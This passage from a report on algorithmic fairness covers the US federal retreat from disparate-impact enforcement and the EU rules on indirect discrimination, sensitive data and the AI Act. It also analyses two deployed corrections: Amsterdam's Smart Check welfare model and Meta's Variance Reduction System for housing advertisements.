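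Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check for disparities. The agency declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other anti-discrimination laws. The rule does not prohibit these checks, but it does not protect lenders that carry them out.

The same rule stops some lenders from openly taking group membership into account through special purpose credit programmes. These programmes let lenders offer credit to people who would otherwise be unlikely to get it, and a programme could require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex. Lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as such a requirement, according to the CFPB's online summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The restriction applies to for-profit lenders. In June 2026, the bureau also withdrew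 its earlier guidance on these programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. Berry (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action (Law360, *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

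Some changes will make gaps between groups harder to measure. The EEOC has voted to propose that employers no longer report the demographics of their workforce, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. In May 2026, the CFPB dropped prices, reasons for refusal and detailed racial and ethnic categories from the data that small-business lenders must report.

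On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over the lending rule in federal court in Massachusetts, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a civil rights group's suit as the second against the rule.

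### State law

Lenders can still be liable under state law despite the federal retreat. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that still have strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, partly over a model that used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest could have tested whether the rate acted as a proxy for race or ethnicity.

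Since January 2026, an Illinois law on AI in employment has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or from using postcodes as a proxy for one. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the ratios between groups' selection rates, but does not require them to meet the four-fifths threshold.

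New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule has brought the two kinds of discrimination claim into direct conflict. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*), arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits. This argument assumes that lenders have no race-neutral way to reduce the disparity, and whether that is true depends on each lender's models.

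### Whether blind deployment is safer

Many lawyers and computer scientists think a developer takes less legal risk by using group labels during training and then deploying a model that does not receive them. Joshua Kroll and colleagues made a version of this argument in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They read *Ricci* as a reason to build fairness into a system from the start, because correcting its results afterwards could itself be discrimination.

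The legal scholar Pauline Kim replied the same year, in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, that *Ricci* does not prevent an employer from checking a model and changing it for future applicants. New Haven had taken an opportunity away from particular firefighters who had already studied for and passed an exam, but future applicants lose no result when an employer revises a model before scoring them.

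A federal appeals court decision, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), supports considering race when designing a test. After litigation over earlier police exams, Nassau County in New York gave applicants a new exam and used data on race to choose which sections to score, but it scored everyone on the same sections. The court held that this was neither disparate treatment nor a violation of the 1991 ban. The county had used race to design the test but not to alter anyone's score. A blind model trained with a fairness constraint works in a similar way, though *Hayden* is older than *Ricci* and binds courts in only three states.

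The main reason for doubt is Lipton and colleagues' point that a blind model can reproduce group thresholds through proxies. An employer could then make the same decisions unlawfully with explicit thresholds or lawfully with proxies, which is hard to defend for anyone who thinks discrimination law should be based on substance. But the 1991 ban refers specifically to scores and cut-offs, so the form of a correction matters under that law.

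Scholars also disagree about what a developer has to justify. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent argued that employers could defend race-aware fairness methods as affirmative action. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim argues that many uses of race in building a model need no special defence because they do not discriminate against anyone. For example, an employer might use race to discover that its labels are less accurate for Black applicants, then collect better labels. Bent's defence has become riskier since the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions in 2023 and the EEOC withdrew its guidance.

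The current federal position is less favourable to both arguments. The CFPB objects that disparate-impact liability can push lenders to balance outcomes by race, and under its commentary the treatment of proxies depends on the lender's intention. In the US, deploying a model that doesn't use group membership is still legally safer than setting a different threshold for each group, especially in hiring, but it doesn't guarantee compliance.

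### Less discriminatory models

A developer can also train many blind models and choose one with a small gap. This is possible because models with almost the same accuracy can treat groups quite differently. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should therefore have a duty to search for alternatives before they deploy a model.

For example, suppose the lender's score does not use group membership as an input, and the lender lowers the threshold from 50% to 40% for everyone. It now approves the 60 people in B with a score of 40%, while approvals in A stay the same because nobody there scores between 40% and 50%. The ratio of approval rates rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and total errors rise from 200 to 212. Lowering the threshold only for B would produce the same decisions, but here the lender applies one rule to everyone.

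A claimant would argue that this is a less discriminatory alternative, and the lender would argue that 36 additional defaults are too many. Under the old Regulation B, the question was whether the alternative would meet the lender's need "as well", but the regulation did not define how much loss of accuracy or profit was acceptable. The result also depends on the data, because a lower threshold for everyone would close less of the gap, and might even widen it, if many people in A had scores between 40% and 50%.

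In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), Talia Gillis and colleagues developed a method for linear models that either finds a fairer model meeting set performance limits or proves that none exists. The proof covers only the chosen type of model and data. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Benjamin Laufer and colleagues warn that a model that looks less discriminatory on the data used to find it may not be less discriminatory for new people. They conclude that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will not work and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness.

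This also gives Cruz and Hardt's experiment a legal use. A company could run a similar search over many models, limited to attribute-blind ones with a common threshold, and check the chosen model on fresh data. The search could find an acceptable alternative or give the company evidence that it had looked for one. It could also give a claimant evidence if the company found a fairer model and did not use it.

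### Indirect discrimination and positive action in the EU

EU law prohibits a neutral rule that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Similar rules cover sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, though not in every area of life. None of these rules requires intent, and there is no general four-fifths threshold. A lender would have to explain why its model is necessary as well as accurate, so a claimant has reason to point to a less harmful model.

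Direct discrimination is much harder to justify, even if using the sensitive attribute improves predictions. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on risk statistics.

Using a proxy for a protected characteristic can still be direct discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had placed its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, but below two metres elsewhere. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. A developer that chooses features because they reveal ethnicity could face a similar argument, even if the aim is to help.

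Member states may allow positive action to compensate for disadvantages, within limits set by the court. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could require a university to appoint a less qualified candidate.

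These cases concern sex and employment, so they don't settle every question about lending or race. But they are a problem for most post-processing by group. Reject option classification, for example, automatically decides borderline cases by group, even if the applicants' scores differ. If national law allowed the preference, a hiring system could come closer to what *Marschall* permits by marking near-ties for a person to review.

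### Sensitive data and the AI Act

A European developer also needs permission to hold the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest set out in law. Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer usually faces fewer obstacles when testing for gaps between women and men than between ethnic groups.

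The restriction also applies to guessing a person's ethnicity. In a 2022 case about declarations of interests in Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that data can fall into a special category if they reveal sensitive information indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation. A European version of BISG would therefore probably need the same legal basis as asking people their ethnicity.

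The EU's AI Act of 2024 created such a basis for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias.

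The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a also sets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies modern security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with a record of that access.
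4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Reweighting and in-training constraints fit these conditions best, because the developer can delete the group labels after training. A system with group thresholds needs each new applicant's ethnicity as long as it runs, which makes it hard to delete the data once the bias is corrected. Deletion is also a problem for blind methods, because the developer needs labels again to check whether the correction still works after the population changes.

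The condition on synthetic data could also be hard to meet. In Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark, two post-processing methods performed best even when the researchers tuned them on private synthetic records. A regulator could cite such results and ask why a bank needs its customers' real ethnicities. But generating realistic synthetic records requires real ones, so the condition may only move the sensitive processing to an earlier stage.

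The permission already applies, but the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties include looking for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and taking measures to correct them. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law does not define how a provider should do this.

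In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities recommended that the permission be clearly limited in scope, used only when strictly necessary and subject to strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. A separate proposal would change the GDPR itself, including by adding an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. As of July 2026, that proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

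Article 4a permits an organisation to process the data for this purpose, but it does not permit direct discrimination. A bank could lawfully use ethnicity to measure a gap between ethnic groups and still break the law by setting a different threshold for each one.

The table compares the main legal risks for race or ethnicity. The US column includes state and private claims that remain possible despite the change in federal enforcement.

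| Methods | Where group data are used | Main risk in the US | Main risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the sensitive attribute | Nowhere, except in audits | Disparate impact through proxies | Indirect discrimination through proxies |
| Reweighting, resampling, relabelling | Training data | Claim that the developer intended to favour a group | Failure to show that sensitive data are strictly necessary |
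| In-training constraints, FRAPPÉ, attribute-blind thresholds | Training or fitting | Disparate treatment through deliberate use of proxies | Conditions on sensitive data; direct discrimination through proxies |
| Choosing among blind models | Testing and selection | Claim that race motivated the choice; disparate impact if a gap remains | Conditions on sensitive data; indirect discrimination if a gap remains |
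| Disparate impact remover, correlation remover | Training data and each new applicant | Disparate treatment; 1991 ban if applied to employment tests | Direct discrimination; continued need for sensitive data |
| Group thresholds, equalized-odds correction, recalibration by group | Fitting and each decision | Disparate treatment; 1991 ban if applied to employment tests | Direct discrimination outside the limits of positive action; continued need for sensitive data |
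| Re-ranking to meet group targets | Each ranking | Disparate treatment, especially in hiring | Automatic preference beyond the limits of positive action |

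## Two deployments: welfare checks in Amsterdam and housing advertisements at Meta

Most of the experiments described so far used records of past decisions. Amsterdam and Meta corrected running systems, and outsiders obtained enough data to see what happened. Amsterdam reweighted the training data of a model that chose welfare applications to investigate. Meta adjusted bids in its advertising auctions so that the people who saw a housing advertisement would better match the people eligible to see it.

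### Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and save €2.4 million a year.

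Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature contributes to a score. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

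A positive decision here is bad for the person, as with COMPAS. A false positive is someone the model flags even though their application did not warrant an investigation.

### Choosing a measure

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
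| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not be flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but a flag was more likely to be a mistake when the applicant was Dutch.

The city decided to equalize the percentage of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the share of flags that are mistaken as a measure because it considered this too focused on the model's efficiency. The city's measure is also more practical, since staff need to check only the people the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, they would also need to know how many of the people it didn't flag were blameless.

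The choice has a less obvious consequence. For any group,

share of the group wrongly flagged = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The table implies base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, meaning the share whose applications staff judged worth investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, the same share as for Dutch applicants, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. Two groups can therefore be equal by the city's measure even though people who do not warrant investigation are more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other.

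### Reweighting by nationality

Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

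The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendencies, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among people whom staff had judged worth investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among the others. In the repeated test, the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged were almost equal, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared. In internal tests the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

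The developers had not tried to correct the gap between men and women, and it persisted. Full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants before reweighting, and the difference grew afterwards. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

Reweighting also widened the gap in how often flags were wrong. This was easy to foresee, because flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often and the correction pushed the model towards flagging more of them. When base rates differ, the theorems rule out only exact equality on every measure, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed.

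Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned officials that balancing the totals for migrants would not protect every subgroup, such as migrant women or those in certain postcodes. Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member body that included welfare recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age. In March 2022, however, the council asked the city to stop the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

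### The live pilot

Smart Check began screening real applications in a 2023 pilot and processed nearly 1,600 of them. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, dates it from April to July.

The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had changed direction since the tests of the original model. The city was also investigating more people than before, and the chance that an investigation would find something had barely changed. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. The project's manager had hoped for about 12 more months of testing.

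The sources disagree about whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application at the same time. Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which made a comparison impossible. According to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked flagged applications before any full investigation, and staff could still refer applications the model had not flagged. Under that procedure, employees knew whether the model had flagged a case when they reviewed it, so their decisions were not an independent comparison.

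### Why the gaps may have reversed

The clearest technical fault concerns the base rate. Staff had judged more than 50% of the training cases worth investigating, but in ordinary practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on the first population will give scores that are too high in the second. If nothing else differs between them, the correction is

true odds = odds given by the score × (odds in the real population / odds in the training data)

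A score of 56% means odds of 1.27. If the training data were half positive and the real rate were 7%, the true odds would be 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096, a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 94%. The real rate is uncertain because the 7% counts caseworkers' suspicions, not confirmed problems, but such an error would explain why the pilot produced so many investigations.

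It explains the reversal less well. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, whereas the new gaps are harder to explain. Changing the threshold can affect these gaps, because groups with equal shares of false positives at one threshold may have unequal shares at another. But that would require the two groups' scores to be distributed in a particular way.

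The training data also covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, perhaps by different standards for different groups. Reweighting balanced nationality and outcome among those 3,400 cases, but the pilot scored everyone who applied. If the original bias was weaker among the 2023 applicants, the same weights could have overcorrected for it.

The reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women on the older applications, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged women more often. The weights did not depend on sex, so reweighting alone can't explain this change. The cause could be a difference in the applicants or in the staff who judged them, or it could be chance.

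The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so staff judgement matters. It also affects the measurement of bias. If investigators in 2023 cleared women more readily than the experts in the earlier test had, the records would show more women wrongly flagged even if the model treated everyone as before.

The pilot was so small that the difference could be due to chance. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the model wrongly flagged people, as well as on the 22%. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a difference of 2.2 percentage points with a 95% interval from about −1 to 5. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 4.4 points, with an interval from just above zero to about 8.

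Others can use the published counts for each group to do this calculation with the real numbers, but they can't identify the cause from those counts, because time, applicants, reviewers and the consequences of a flag all changed together. One test would be to run the original model on the pilot applications and see whether its gaps reversed too. But many of the people whom only the original model flagged would not have had a full investigation. Researchers would also need individual records, which data protection law prevented the city from sharing. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data.

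Bias remained in the process after the city stopped the pilot. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times.

### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its algorithms skewed the delivery of housing advertisements by sex and race even within the audience an advertiser had chosen. Under a settlement a federal court approved the same month, Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

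The system compares two ratios for each group g and each advertisement. Both are calculated from impressions, the times an advertisement appears on someone's screen.

eligible ratio = impressions of any advertisement that eligible members of g received in the last 30 days / all such impressions in the eligible audience

delivery ratio = this advertisement's impressions shown to g / all of its impressions

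The eligible audience consists of active users who fit the advertiser's targeting. The eligible ratio is based on impressions, so heavy users have more weight. If an audience contains 100 men who each saw 10 advertisements last month and 100 women who each saw 30, the eligible ratio is 25% for men and 75% for women.

The settlement then defines

variance = ½ × Σ_g | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

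This variance is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match, which is different from variance in statistics. Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, and Meta shows an advertisement 400 times to men and 600 times to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, and moving 100 of the 1,000 impressions from women to men would bring it to zero. For race, Meta applies the formula to four categories, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes.

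### Adjusting the bids

Each time a user is about to see an advertisement, Meta holds an auction among those aimed at that user. The winner has the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta choose the bids. The Variance Reduction System changes a multiplier on the bid. In made-up units, an advertisement with a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05 has a total value of 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, and loses to a rival with a total of 0.28. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.29 and the advertisement wins.

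Meta measures the advertisement's variance after every k impressions, and the system then adjusts its strategy. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) gives an example with k = 15. Small campaigns are harder to balance because they allow fewer adjustments. In this example, an advertisement with 15,000 impressions gets 1,000 rounds of adjustment, while one with 150 impressions gets only 10.

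The part of the system that changes bids receives the variance for the advertisement as a whole, with random noise added for privacy, and a numerical summary of how each user has interacted with content and advertisements. Meta trained it in simulations to predict which adjustments would reduce the variance. It does not receive any individual's sex, age or estimated race, but Meta acknowledges that the summaries probably correlate to some extent with demographic groups. Lipton and colleagues' objection to blind corrections therefore also applies here, since the system can favour a group by favouring behaviour typical of it.

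### Targets and gaps in them

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on how many housing advertisements had to stay within set limits:

| Condition | At least 300 impressions | At least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex no more than 10% | 90.2% of advertisements | 91.7% |
| Variance by sex no more than 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Variance by estimated race no more than 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
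| Variance by estimated race no more than 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The limits are in percentage points, so they protect small groups less. A group with an eligible ratio of 12% could receive 2% of an advertisement's impressions, a sixth of its share, and the variance would still be 10 percentage points.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies other ways to meet the targets without helping many people. Meta could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero if men and women had equal eligible ratios.

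The targets also count advertisements rather than impressions, so an advertisement with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues illustrate this with a sample of almost 33,000 political advertisements that received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The race target lets 19% of advertisements exceed the 10% limit. If those were the 19% with the most impressions, they would account for 79% of the sample's impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exempted large campaigns, and its own explanation of the system suggests that they would be easier to balance.

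Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system does not address discrimination against combinations of groups, such as Black women.

### Paired advertisements

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary customers, running each advertisement once with the system on and once with it off. The advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They turned the system on by declaring an advertisement to be for housing. Real housing advertisements would not have worked because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, so the system would have been on both times.

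Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not report viewers' race, so for the race tests the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from where they lived. Every advertisement ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. The researchers tested each of the six advertisements three times for race and three times for sex, which gave them 36 pairs.

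The system reduced the racial variance in audiences from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by sex needed less correction, since it was below 5% for 15 of the 18 advertisements even without the system.

These figures depend on an estimate because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios. They instead used the average delivery ratios of the advertisements that ran with the system on. This makes those advertisements look close to the target almost by construction, but a separate check supports the estimate. Meta had matched more of the white voters and women on the lists to real accounts, and the matched audiences were about 43% Black and 45% male, close to the estimated eligible ratios of 42% and 45%.

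The system made the advertisements more balanced, but it reduced the number of people they reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. The higher cost mostly follows from the smaller reach, because with a fixed budget, reaching 9.8% fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%.

The researchers expected the advertisement for the hair product to reach mostly Black women, and the system reduced the number of Black users and women who saw it. But in four of the six tests, both of the groups being compared saw it less, which is levelling down. In a fifth test, one group's exposure fell substantially without a matching gain for the other.

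Meta had written in 2023 that changing the multiplier does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, since the price also depends on rival advertisements and quality. That concerns the price in each auction, whereas the researchers measured the cost per person, which can rise either because auction prices rise or because the same people see an advertisement more often. Their design can't fully separate these causes. The two copies of each advertisement also had different audiences, to stop them from bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may have differed between them.

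Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, for which it had no legal targets to meet, but the system seemed much weaker there. The hair product advertisement reached an audience that was 43–44% Black when the researchers declared it as housing, 55–60% when they declared it as employment or credit, and 60–65% with the system off. These figures come from one advertisement tested on three audiences, so the exact difference is uncertain.

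### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested whether a balanced audience has to cost more. They divided each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. Across 36 comparisons, splitting the budget nearly always reached more people in every group they examined, at a lower cost per person.

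Splitting money equally does not guarantee equal impressions, because some audiences cost more to reach. The number of campaigns also grows quickly as attributes are added. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target by race or sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could divide budgets for advertisers, using the estimates of race it already makes. But Meta would then be openly dividing spending by race, which carries more risk of a disparate-treatment claim than a system that uses only totals.

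The experiment shows that the extra cost came from Meta's design and that delivery can be balanced without it. Imana and colleagues also suggest that Meta could require the system to deliver at least as many impressions as before, or could pay part of the cost itself.

### The end of court oversight

The agreement kept Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026. It is unclear what has happened to the Variance Reduction System since then. The Justice Department last updated its summary of the case in January 2025, when the outside reviewer had issued five reports. By the time the oversight was due to end, federal policy had turned against disparate-impact liability, so the government had less reason to seek an extension. Meta could have kept the system voluntarily, as it had for employment and credit, but the results in those categories were weaker, so even if the system is still running,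 it may not meet the housing targets.

### Measurement, costs and outside checks

Meta could respond to changes faster than Amsterdam because it could estimate the make-up of an advertisement's audience as soon as the advertisement appeared, then change the bids within the same campaign. Amsterdam learned whether a flag was wrong only after staff had examined the application, and the weights were already built into the model. If applicants changed, the city had to collect new outcomes and retrain the model.

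Amsterdam's measure was closer than Meta's to the harm it was meant to prevent. A needless investigation is itself a burden, but seeing a housing advertisement comes several steps before getting a home. Under Meta's measure, any difference in delivery also counts as something to correct, even if one group is less interested in what an advertisement offers. Meta raised the question of whether such differences should be corrected but left it open.

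The two deployments burdened different people. Amsterdam spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and some applicants went through needless investigations during the pilot. Meta presumably paid to develop its system, but in the paired tests advertisers paid more per person reached, and fewer people saw the advertisements.

Outsiders could examine Smart Check much more closely than Meta's system. Amsterdam released several versions of the model and its code, ran tests that journalists had designed, and gave them the totals, which they had to trust. Guidehouse, the firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, worked from totals that Meta supplied, with noise added for privacy. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid it. Guidehouse could check Meta's arithmetic, but it received no information about costs and did not run its own advertisements,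 so it could not have found the fall in reach.

Imana and colleagues found it with $20 campaigns and published their data in *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts*. Other researchers could repeat the tests to see whether the system still works, as long as Meta continues to let advertisers upload audiences and see where their viewers live.
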